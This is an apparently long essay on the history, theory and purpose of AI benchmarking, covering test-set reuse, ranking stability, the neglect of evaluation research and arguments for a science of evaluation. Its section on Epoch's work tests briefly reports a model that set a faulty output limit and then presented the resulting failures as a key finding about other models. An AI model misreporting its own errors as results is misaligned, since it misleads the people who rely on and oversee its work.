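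Feldman and colleagues showed that having more possible answers can also reduce the worst possible bias. With m categories instead of two, it is roughly the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring logarithms. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that can be up to about 30 times smaller than √(k/n). A third explanation is that new models tend to make many of the same mistakes as old ones, so a thousand models are not a thousand independent tries. Barocas and colleagues think the theory still lags behind the practice.

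These results mostly concern models that differ substantially, often by years of work. Rankings of similar models are less reliable. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Xavier Bouthillier and others argued that many claimed records in language and vision disappear after accounting for random variation. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas, cites work suggesting that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods. Benchmark rankings could reliably separate AlexNet from its 2012 rivals, but they often can't show which of the top two entries on a crowded leaderboard is better.

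### Good rankings and a narrower field

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". By statistical standards, researchers misused their test sets so badly that the results should have been worthless, yet the field advanced. He regards model rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they mostly stay the same from one data set to the next even though scores change. He writes that researchers took benchmarks for granted, never worked out the methodology behind them, and got away with it "mostly by sheer luck".

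Hardt doubts that the luck will last, because some of the conditions that kept rankings stable don't hold for language models. In the ImageNet era, everyone trained on the same data. Companies now train their models on much of the internet, so one model may beat another only because its training data included more material that resembles the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

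Current benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so adding weaker models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 2 points to 1. The organisers then add two weak models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but beat A and lose to B on the third. B now leads by 7 points to 6, although neither A nor B has changed.

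Koch and Peterson focus more on how benchmarks affected the rest of the field, arguing that they led researchers to care about a single quality, predictive accuracy. Early machine learning papers often graphed accuracy against the number of training examples, so a program could stand out by learning from little data. Tables of accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is to slightly improve the current best model.

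To see whether the field had narrowed, Koch and Peterson used 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how often researchers published on different approaches. After 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while the number on other approaches stayed flat, so the other approaches' share of a growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call this a "monoculture", like a farm that grows a single crop. They list its drawbacks, such as models that nobody can explain and that use enormous amounts of data and electricity, but also grant that it produced extraordinary progress.

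The figures show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks were the cause. Researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years before AlexNet while still working on many kinds of program. Koch and Peterson attribute this to reviewers who still valued other qualities and to computers that were too slow for any one approach to pull far ahead. The field narrowed when larger networks with more data kept winning and the companies that owned the data and computers had good reason to continue. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a newer version of the argument, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded what deep learning did best, while the difficulty of seeing how deep learning worked made it harder to judge in any other way. Some of the other approaches may also have been worse, which a count of papers can't rule out.

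The history of neural networks is better evidence that rankings can mislead a field. In the 1990s, a rival method, the support vector machine, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten-digit benchmarks. Barocas and colleagues give this as one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks, whose advantage became clear only with newer benchmarks such as ImageNet. The digit rankings may have been correct for digits, but they did not predict which method would work better with far more data and faster computers, and researchers who relied on them gave up on the better one. Hardt's findings about stable rankings don't cover this case, because ImageNot is deliberately the same size as ImageNet.

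Otherwise the two accounts are compatible. Hardt lists the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they stifle more creative research, and says they are all true. A benchmark can rank models correctly by accuracy while researchers neglect every quality it doesn't score.

### How much theory there was in 2014

If Hernández-Orallo meant that AI researchers gave testing little importance, the objection shows that he was wrong. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they seldom studied testing itself. By his lecture in September 2014, researchers had been competing on shared test sets for more than 25 years and had known about the danger of reusing test sets for over 40. Most of the work that explains why reuse did so little harm appeared after the lecture. Blum and Hardt published their leaderboard in 2015, and the rebuilt test sets, the Kaggle study and the analysis of many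 categories all date from 2019.

There was some earlier work. Hoeffding's inequality was half a century old, NIST had people who designed and ran tests for DARPA, and Aha recalled that researchers understood the limitations of the UCI approach well by 1995. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that philosophers of science have paid benchmarks little attention, and their own account of what a score can justify dates from 2025. The group working on the theory still looks small. One researcher, Hardt, contributed to the leaderboard, the analysis of many categories and ImageNot.

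## Why did so few researchers study evaluation itself?

People who wanted AI researchers to take evaluation more seriously have blamed its neglect on at least six things: vague methods, a goal that made passing tests seem enough, the prestige of new models, disagreement about intelligence, rapid progress, and cost. Most of the evidence is their own testimony, and none of them measured how much each cause contributed. Some of them were also explaining why researchers tested badly or neglected data, which is a slightly different question from why so few studied testing.

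### Vague methods and faith in building

In 1988, three years before Cohen published his survey of the AAAI papers, he and Adele Howe argued that evaluation was not standard practice in AI partly because the field's methodology was vague. Researchers in other sciences had standard ways to design experiments and analyse results, and their readers expected to see both in a paper. AI researchers had only a faith, "often groundless and misleading", that building a program is somehow informative.

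Cohen and Howe divided a research project into five stages and listed questions to ask at each.

1. Researchers turn a topic that interests them into a task for a computer, with a rough idea of how to do it. They should ask whether the task still represents a wider class of tasks, and how they would recognise a solution.
2. They turn the rough idea into a specific method. They should state its assumptions and say when it won't work.
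3. They build a program that uses the method. They should ask whether they have tuned it to a particular example, and whether they can predict how it will perform.
4. They design experiments. They should decide how many examples are enough, what to compare the program with, and who defines good performance.
5. They run the experiments and analyse the results. They should ask why the program works, where it fails, and whether it did what they predicted.

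The cycle then starts again with whatever they have learned. Cohen and Howe thought that most people associated evaluation only with the last stage, when it may be too late. Cohen had once helped build a program that chose portfolios for investors, and vaguely planned to compare it with a human portfolio manager. When the program was ready, he found he couldn't, because there are many good portfolios and the program and the manager rarely chose the same one. He and Howe did better with a program that designed pulley systems and heat sinks. They ran 125 experiments on different versions of it, removing selected components to see how each affected the designs.

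They thought researchers seldom did this because programming is absorbing. Someone who starts writing a program to try out an idea easily ends up building a whole system and forgets that the point was to learn something about the method. They wrote, "We build too many systems and evaluate too few."

This fits McCarthy's typical PhD thesis and the system-centred papers that Cohen later counted. But Cohen and Howe also reported two reactions to their article that suggest a cause other than a lack of methods. A reviewer saw no problem and told them they were wasting their time because AI methodology was "just fine". A friend didn't think that working on methodology counted as research, and dismissed the article as a "metapaper", not worth the time it would take from substantive research.

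AI's evaluation methods stayed vague because few people worked on them, so their vagueness can't fully explain the neglect. When DARPA's managers introduced a precise method in the late 1980s, speech researchers began to test constantly, but few studied what the tests could show. Vagueness could still explain this if DARPA's method made scoring precise but left the interpretation of scores as vague as before.

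### A goal that made task success enough

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had defined it more practically in 1968 as getting machines to do "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans".

The two definitions call for different tests. If a chess program beats the world champion, it has succeeded by Minsky's definition, because people need intelligence to play chess well, and a tester only has to count the wins. A tester using McCarthy's definition still has to find out whether the program is intelligent. McCarthy thought chess programs made up for a lack of understanding with enormous amounts of calculation, and he took this need as a sign that their designers didn't understand the mechanisms involved. He complained that competition had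 displaced the scientific study of chess, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to win races.

Hernández-Orallo argues that most AI research matches Minsky's definition better, so evaluators check whether machines do tasks well instead of testing their intelligence. Engineers have therefore solved one task after another with programs that aren't intelligent. He adds that a task score may reflect the designers more than the program. For example, the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue arguably beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

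*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also traces task-based testing to Minsky, who saw the mind as a large collection of separate skills. This view was so dominant that until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often didn't mention learning. Researchers who think of intelligence this way have little reason to test how quickly a program can learn a new skill.

The definitions explain why ability-oriented evaluation was rare, but not why researchers were careless about evaluating task performance. If success at tasks was the only aim, researchers should have measured it thoroughly, yet most of the AAAI papers in 1990 did not demonstrate performance. Someone who cares only about tasks also needs to know whether the tasks in a test represent the real job. It is also unclear whether the definitions influenced anyone. Minsky may have been describing what his colleagues were already doing, and McCarthy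 proposed a task test in 1984 despite his own definition.

### Prestige for new models

The most detailed evidence about prestige concerns data, not evaluation. It comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), whose title comes from a remark by someone working on healthcare in India. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection, where mistakes can hurt people. Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on projects there. The number was 16 for the United States and 14 for East and West African countries. Startups employed 28 of the interviewees, large companies 16 and universities nine.

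The interviewees said that working on models was the way to gain prestige and advance. Papers about models brought citations, which helped people compete for jobs and research residencies. Work on data was slow, hard to track and seldom rewarded. The interviewees' courses had mostly used clean, ready-made data sets, so many had never learned to collect data, although 74% of them had to do so.

As a result, 92% of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes damage later, and 45% reported two or more in a single project. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who were supposed to use it disputed the predictions. The data turned out to be missing most of the poaching attacks. Evaluating the model on examples held back from the same data could not have exposed the problem, because those attacks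 would have been missing from the test too. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that developers measure how well a model fits the data but have no standard way to measure how well the data represent the world.

In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) surveyed research on data sets for vision and language and found a similar culture. As researchers came to rely on ever larger collections from the web, they dismissed skilled labelling as slow and expensive. Paullada and colleagues also conclude that the intense focus on benchmarks crowds out work that carefully connects a model to the subject it is meant to model.

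Neither paper shows that evaluation research lacked prestige. Sambasivan and colleagues relied on self-reports, recruited some participants through personal contacts, and were arguing for data work to have higher status. Paullada and colleagues collected criticisms of the field but did not try to measure the problems' causes.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Lipton and Steinhardt, says that a typical machine learning paper takes a problem, presents an algorithm for it and reports experiments. Someone who wants to ask whether the problem is valid can't easily write a paper of this kind, so Lipton and Steinhardt asked conferences to make room for critical writing. They also say that reviewers highly value technical novelty. Early in his PhD, Zachary Lipton heard from an experienced colleague that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers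 of its depth. In 2026, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez was still complaining in *Position* of a "complexity premium", meaning that reviewers take large models and intricate theory more seriously than a simple experiment that isolates one mechanism. Both papers are insiders' arguments and offer no data on reviewing.

The success of some benchmark makers counts against this explanation. CIFAR-10 appears in thousands of papers, and researchers normally cite the makers of the data they use. So a researcher could become well known by creating a test, though perhaps not by asking what it measured. Settling the matter would require comparing how papers about evaluation and papers about models fare in review and citation, and which authors get hired. None of these writers made that comparison. Simply comparing review scores might not work, if the title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research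 Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) is correct.

### No agreement on what intelligence is

Intelligence is hard to measure without an agreed definition. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) notes that there has never been a consensus on a formal one. McCarthy answered "Not yet" when he asked himself whether there was a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence.

Researchers also can't simply borrow the tests that psychologists give to people. One such test asks a child to repeat a string of digits, and McCarthy points out that children who do this well also tend to do well at other mental tasks. Repeating digits is trivial for a computer, so the result doesn't show what else the computer can do. In 2003, researchers showed that very simple programs could pass IQ tests. According to Hernández-Orallo, this abruptly halted a line of work that had derived similar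 exercises from the theory of computation, at least as a way to test machines for general intelligence.

But the dispute over how to define intelligence didn't stop everyone from trying to measure it. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) proposed a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines. Psychologists don't agree on a definition either, and they still built a large discipline around measuring intelligence.

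Much of evaluation doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Researchers can ask whether the speakers in TIMIT are typical of Americans without one. So although disagreement about intelligence is a good explanation for the shortage of ability tests, it doesn't explain well why so few people studied ordinary benchmarks.

### Progress that removed the pressure

Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that rapid progress made researchers complacent, so that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Reviewers may accept a flawed paper because its results are good and because the authors might otherwise submit it elsewhere without fixing it. They call this explanation speculation, but they give examples of what researchers missed. In 2018, Gábor Melis and others re-examined a series of improvements in language modelling that the original researchers had credited to new designs. Most of the benefit came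 from more careful tuning of the settings, and with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

Another example is a benchmark that was supposed to test whether programs understood news articles. Researchers had been reporting scores on it for "reading comprehension," but it required very little comprehension. In 2016, Danqi Chen and two colleagues examined its questions and found that a program could answer 73% of them from a single sentence and that only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

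Stella Biderman and colleagues, in a different 2026 paper also called *Position*, see a pattern from other fields, in which success hid the lack of an explanation. Doctors refined their treatments before they knew what caused disease, and early aircraft designers adjusted wings by trial and error until the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel. Biderman and colleagues mainly want researchers to study how models change during training, but they blame the same habit of improving benchmark scores without learning why models behave as they do.

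Researchers may also have had good reasons not to check which parts of their methods mattered. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the AlexNet paper introduced several techniques at once without testing each separately, and that some later turned out to be unnecessary. The experiments were so expensive and the result so important that waiting for the extra tests might not have been worth it. But they also say that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies, so rigour and progress were compatible.

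The timing is a problem for this explanation. Paullada and colleagues cite dozens of works on flaws in data sets and benchmarks, mostly from the few years before 2020, when scores were rising quickly. In some of these studies, researchers removed so much of each question that a person could do little better than guess, and the models still did well. Claims of "super-human" performance seem to have made some people suspicious enough to check. Progress may have reduced interest in evaluation at first and then revived it, though a survey of critical papers can't show what share of the field was involved.

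### Cost and embarrassment

Sambasivan and colleagues heard that it was hard to persuade clients and funders to pay for good data, especially in India and in East and West African countries. Clients expected "magic". They wanted high performance and took little interest in how safe the system was or how its makers had achieved the result. In response, some developers artificially improved their models' performance for demonstrations. A client who pays for a rigorous test may discover that the product doesn't work, which neither the client nor the developer may want to know. Researchers who experienced the aftermath of the ALPAC report knew that a negative assessment could damage a whole field's funding.

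Paullada and colleagues expect that careful data sets would take more time, money and effort to build than the most celebrated benchmarks did, and would be smaller as a result. Testing large models is also expensive. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez argues that small groups with a good idea often can't afford the extensive experiments that reviewers demand, though big laboratories can.

But a lot of useful testing takes little work. Sambasivan and colleagues mention models for detecting eye disease that developers had trained on clean images and that failed in use because of small specks of dust. A trial with a few dusty images would probably have revealed this. Lipton and Steinhardt say that their recommendations often require only a few more days of experiments. Cohen and Howe even saw the long time it took to build AI programs as a reason to evaluate them, because they thought researchers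 should learn all they could from a program before dropping it.

DARPA is the clearest counterexample because it paid for regular tests, but most of its money went to running them. Funders may be much more interested in paying for scores than in paying for research on whether the scores mean anything.

### Which explanations fit both periods

Before shared benchmarks, AI researchers often tested too little. Once they had benchmarks, they tested constantly, but few seem to have studied testing itself until the late 2010s. An explanation for the whole period has to apply both before and after shared benchmarks.

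Rapid progress can't explain the neglect in both periods, because McCarthy, Cohen and Howe were complaining about it long before deep learning succeeded. Minsky's definition explains the benchmark era well but the earlier one badly, since many researchers then didn't even check whether their programs could do the task. Vague methods explain the 1980s, but they explain the later period only if the vagueness is about what scores show. The dispute over intelligence lasted through both periods, but it matters only for some kinds of evaluation. Cost was also a factor in both, although it can't explain why researchers skipped the cheap tests.

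Of the possible explanations, evaluation's low prestige fits best, though the evidence for it is no stronger than for the others. In 1988, a friend of Cohen and Howe didn't regard methodology as substantive research. By the 2010s, researchers were competing for record scores instead of building elaborate systems, but someone who studied the tests was still outside the main competition. Low prestige doesn't explain why the field admired new systems so much. Minsky's definition of AI may be part of the answer, since people who want machines that do tasks will naturally admire those who build them. If so, the explanations based on prestige and on Minsky's definition are compatible.

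There may also be less to explain than the critics assume. None of them compared the number of people studying evaluation in AI with the number studying measurement in a field such as chemistry, so AI may not have been unusual. A better test of the prestige explanation would be to find a conference that began to welcome evaluation papers while methods and costs stayed much the same, and see whether more researchers took up the subject.

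## What are the arguments for making evaluation a mainstream science?

Anyone who wants evaluation to become a mainstream science has to show that researchers, or the people who use their systems, lose something without it. Low prestige may explain why few AI researchers studied evaluation, but it doesn't follow that more of them should have, because a field can reasonably leave a subject to a few specialists.

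Weidinger and colleagues describe a science of evaluation whose practitioners would draw testable hypotheses from theories about what they measure. Their instruments would give consistent results that also held outside the test. They would refine those instruments for years, whereas the makers of a new benchmark now expect it to lose most of its usefulness within months. The arguments for such a science concern what scores mean, whether they predict performance in use, how long they stay useful, and public safety.

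### Validity

1. People treat benchmark scores as evidence about constructs, such as reasoning or harmlessness.
2. A score is evidence about a construct only if someone has said what the construct is and why the test should reflect it.
3. For many benchmarks, nobody has done so.

Therefore, AI needs researchers who define constructs and check tests against them.

The main support for the third premise comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), in which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The reviewers recorded what the makers wanted to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract that was not clearly defined. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, and 27% of the benchmarks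 relied on tasks chosen for convenience.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, to explain the danger of convenient tasks. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on old AIME questions therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle awkward numbers, just as the company's 85% didn't show how its model would do on long sums.

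The reviewers could judge only what benchmark makers had written. A maker may choose tasks well and forget to explain the choice, so the percentages don't show how many benchmarks are invalid. But if a maker doesn't define what the benchmark is meant to measure, readers can't check whether the tasks measure it.

In another paper called *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI researchers could learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias. They borrow a framework that separates the background concept (everything people might mean by a term), the systematised concept (one explicit definition), the measurement instruments (the procedures that produce numbers) and the measurements themselves.

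In their example, evaluators want to know how much text demeaning to social groups a system produces. The background concept covers every group and everything anyone might mean by "demeaning". To narrow it, the evaluators choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then look in psychology and linguistics for patterns of wording that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. For each pattern, they define a variable as the number of times it occurs in an output, and their measure is the sum of these variables. Nobody has labelled any text yet, so people who know nothing about machine learning, including members of the groups, can help debate the definition.

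Next, the evaluators develop their instruments. They decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or cheaper online workers should count the patterns. They also write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot study to find ambiguities. Then they choose a population of outputs, such as a month of customer conversations, and apply the instruments to a sample from it.

Suppose one output calls people over 40 "broken machines" that someone should "put out to pasture". It compares them to objects and to animals, two of the listed patterns, so it scores 2. Another output contains a common slur but none of the patterns, so it scores 0. Wallach and colleagues imagine a coworker noticing that the definition omits slurs. More careful labellers would not solve this problem, because they would still be applying the same definition. Adding the counts also treats every pattern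 as equally bad, which the people involved may dispute.

The colleague's objection belongs to the last step, in which the evaluators check whether their definition and results are valid. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity. Face validity, the simplest, is whether something looks reasonable. Convergent validity is whether the results agree with other measures of the same concept, and predictive validity is whether they predict something related to the concept, such as user complaints. Evaluators have to repeat the checks whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

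Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score by itself shows only how a model did on one data set under one scoring rule. Any further conclusion requires assumptions about the task, the scoring rule and the source of the data. One of their examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on several thousand American families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. Even the best predictions were poor. This shows that such outcomes are inherently hard to predict only if the data contained the relevant facts and the teams' methods were good enough to use them. The weaker conclusion that one team predicted better than another on these data requires neither assumption.

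One might object that scientists don't have to define something before they measure it. People built thermometers long before anyone could explain what temperature was, and Weidinger and colleagues themselves present thermometers as an example to follow. Perhaps AI researchers should keep building tests and work out the definitions later.

The objection is right about the order of events, and Wallach and colleagues also expect evaluators to revise their definitions after trying to apply them. But when thermometers disagreed, people investigated why. They learned that the choice of liquid mattered, and trying to calibrate the instruments taught them more about temperature. AI researchers could start with imperfect tests too, provided that some of them then studied why the tests disagree, and the argument from validity is that too few people do this.

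### Prediction

A buyer may not care about constructs. If a benchmark reliably forecasts which model will do the buyer's work best, it is useful even if nobody knows what it measures. This suggests a different argument:

1. People use scores to decide which systems to buy, release or restrict.
2. Scores help with these decisions only if they forecast performance in use.
3. Researchers seldom check the forecasts, and the few checks have given mixed results.

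Therefore, AI needs research on when scores forecast performance and when they don't.

Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content) considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran an unusually direct test by giving models its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

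*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the standards it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Both models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

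Epoch also combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general capability. In October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. These scores are close, and the two models had also done about equally well at Epoch's work.

A month later, the index was a poorer guide to performance on Epoch's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, which gave a buyer relying on it no reason to prefer either, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

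The comparison has serious limits. Epoch is a single employer that does unusual work, and people graded the results by hand, so another organisation might have judged the same faults differently. Six models are too few to show how well the index predicts performance in general. Small sets of tasks also produce large gaps easily. Epoch used 11 tasks in October, and if that many tasks are weighted equally, one model can lead another by 18 points just by completing two tasks that the other fails entirely.

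Epoch's selection of tasks also matters. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch removes tasks that models can do, it is less surprising that models fail all the remaining ones.

Another test that month put the two leaders in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. The two results are compatible because "real work" includes many kinds of tasks. An architect's office can't tell from either result which model will suit it better.

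The same difficulty appears in three benchmarks of economically valuable work that Brand and Burnham compared in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | How evaluators score the work | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Experts compare it with the freelancer's work | 4% |
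| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model checks it against a list of facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% |

A reader who saw only one of these scores could conclude that AI was close to doing office work or nowhere near it. Models did much better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though the APEX-Agents tasks take people less time, so task length doesn't explain the differences. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval gives a model only the information it needs, while APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

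The low score on the Remote Labor Index may also have understated what the models could do. In the first round, they had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Since then, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Fable 5. The testers had also improved the software through which the models worked, so better models don't account for all of the increase.

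Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on the three benchmarks to be more useful, but they don't expect higher scores to show that AI can do whole jobs. Each benchmark task comes with fixed instructions, while people at work ask questions, receive feedback and have to know their employer's policies.

For a frequent task whose mistakes are obvious and do little harm, buyers do well to try a model on their own work, as Epoch did. This is probably better than consulting any benchmark, and some might argue that it means buyers don't need a science of prediction.

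Having buyers try a model themselves works less well for rare failures. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 uses. A buyer who tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake, and would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By the time a small firm had checked the results, the supplier might have released a new version. Buyers also have to work out whether the tasks they tried represent the ones they will have next year.

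### Accumulation

Epoch's removal of the chart-making task is a small example of what happens to most AI tests:

1. To find out how a field is changing, researchers have to compare new results with old ones.
2. When models come close to the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one.
3. The new scores are not comparable with the old ones unless someone has worked out how the two tests relate.

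Therefore, AI needs people who connect tests over time and preserve what they have learned from them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra launched with a score of 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space (OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%). Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two percentages don't refer to exactly the same test.

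A test can't distinguish models well when their scores are near the top or bottom of its range. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, so a model at 5% had solved two or three of them, and one lucky answer could change the ranking. When a model scores 97.6%, a much better one can score at most 2.4 points higher. Finding out whether mathematical ability grows faster in 2027 than it did in 2026 will require another test.

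This may not be a loss. A test that models have nearly solved has served its purpose, because researchers have learned that models can now solve problems of that kind. Continuing to use a test that every model passes, just to have an unbroken series of scores, would make little sense.

But researchers can replace a test and still find out how the old and new ones relate. Mantell and Stewart give an example from *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy video game. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the game's hardest level and 35% at the hardest level of the sequel. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so these scores don't show that the model was twice as good at the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Results from people who have played both games can link the two scores, much as contest organisers can use old opponents to compare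 champions from different years.

Epoch's index does something similar for benchmarks. It connects tests through models that have taken several of them, with a calculation that resembles item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. So the sceptic can answer that the problem already has a solution.

The index is an improvement, but a single score can hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the index scores that Epoch published before its October figures. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a model for programming could have picked the wrong one by looking only at the overall score.

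A common scale does not explain the results either. The model that almost completed FrontierMath also mistook its own faulty set-up for a scientific finding. If researchers knew why skill at one task did not bring skill at the other, they could still use that knowledge after both tests were obsolete. They could also reuse what they learned about how tests go wrong. Epoch has started to review benchmarks. In the October round, it judged one sound and three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others.

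### Public safety

1. People use general-purpose AI in medicine, law and education, where mistakes can hurt them.
2. Drugs, cars and aircraft became safer partly because people developed good tests and institutions that could act on the results.
3. AI is similar enough for the same approach to help.

Therefore, AI should develop tests and institutions of this kind.

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from the older fields. The first is that tests have to reflect what happens in the real world. Drug companies test in stages to limit the risk to patients, and aircraft designers begin with simulations. But some problems appear only in use, so doctors, patients and manufacturers also report harm after release. Reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health authorities adjusted their dosage advice for the group most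 affected, males aged 12 to 17. Reports about medical devices that failed for patients of some races led to new guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in trials.

AI developers could use such reports in the same way. Suppose a model writes working programs, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand and misapply them. Developers could then test whether the programs are readable as well as whether they run.

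The second lesson is that people have to keep revising what they measure. The car industry first blamed drivers for accidents, so the remedies were driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention turned to "crashworthiness", how well a car's design protects people in a crash. European regulators later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest evaluating the risk of misinformation from AI in three parts. Evaluators can check a model's output for false statements, but they need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes them. They also have to study the wider system in which people use the model to find out whether the statements spread. A benchmark of factual questions covers only the first part.

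The third lesson is that testing needs institutions with money and authority. Evaluators could once run a typical language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, running HELM, Stanford's collection of tests, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

Weidinger and colleagues' main examples of institutions are the American agencies for food and drugs and for road safety. In 1902, Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, began feeding suspected poisons to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad" to learn what common food additives did to them. Weidinger and colleagues say the Food and Drug Administration made this work possible after a 1938 law, but Wiley had died in 1930. The correct order supports their argument better, since it shows that measurement research can come before the authority to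 enforce its results.

They also cite an official estimate that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The estimate starts six years before the law that created the road safety agency, and the lives saved depended on manufacturers fitting better equipment and on people using it. So the history is good evidence that measurement, engineering and enforcement work well together, but it doesn't show what measurement achieves alone.

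The third premise of the argument is the weakest. A drug company tests a drug for a particular disease, and a car maker knows people will drive the car on roads, but developers of general-purpose AI deliberately leave its uses open. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to define what to measure. They add that the same input can produce different outputs and that developers can't easily trace an output back to a design choice. They also say that people may form relationships with a system that change over months, a problem that crash tests don't have.

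AI evaluation also differs from drug testing in speed. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, while trials of a new drug often take years. If every new version of a model needed a full trial, its maker would usually have replaced it before the results came out.

Drugs also have open-ended uses, because doctors can prescribe them for conditions that the trials did not cover. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses and monitor the others. Evaluators could similarly assess an AI system for one use, such as summarising patients' notes in a particular hospital, without assessing its ability to give legal advice. The analogy therefore holds for specified uses, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like, where regulators would have to rely on monitoring much more than they do for drugs.

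AI evaluators need research to learn whether test results for one version of a system reveal anything about the next. Drug regulators rarely face this question, because the chemical they approved stays the same. Such differences between AI and older products strengthen the case for research on evaluation, even though they make existing institutions less suitable to copy.

### Did benchmarks succeed without a theory?

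The field's record is the strongest evidence against all four arguments. Hardt's account of the ImageNet years shows that researchers made enormous progress with little theory of what they were doing. They might have made less if they had stopped to define "image classification".

This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to rank methods. A researcher comparing two designs needs to know which is better, and can tolerate a test that is too easy or uses the wrong pictures if these flaws affect both designs about equally. That is why the rebuilt ImageNet test reassured researchers even though every model scored lower on it.

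Users need to know how often a system will fail on their own cases and how serious the failures will be, which they can't learn from a ranking alone. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on a medical benchmark, but 60% and 50% on a hospital's own records. The benchmark ranked them correctly, so a researcher who used it to choose which design to develop further would have made the right choice. But a hospital that bought the first model expecting 90% accuracy would have a system that was wrong four times in ten, and it might have done better to buy neither.

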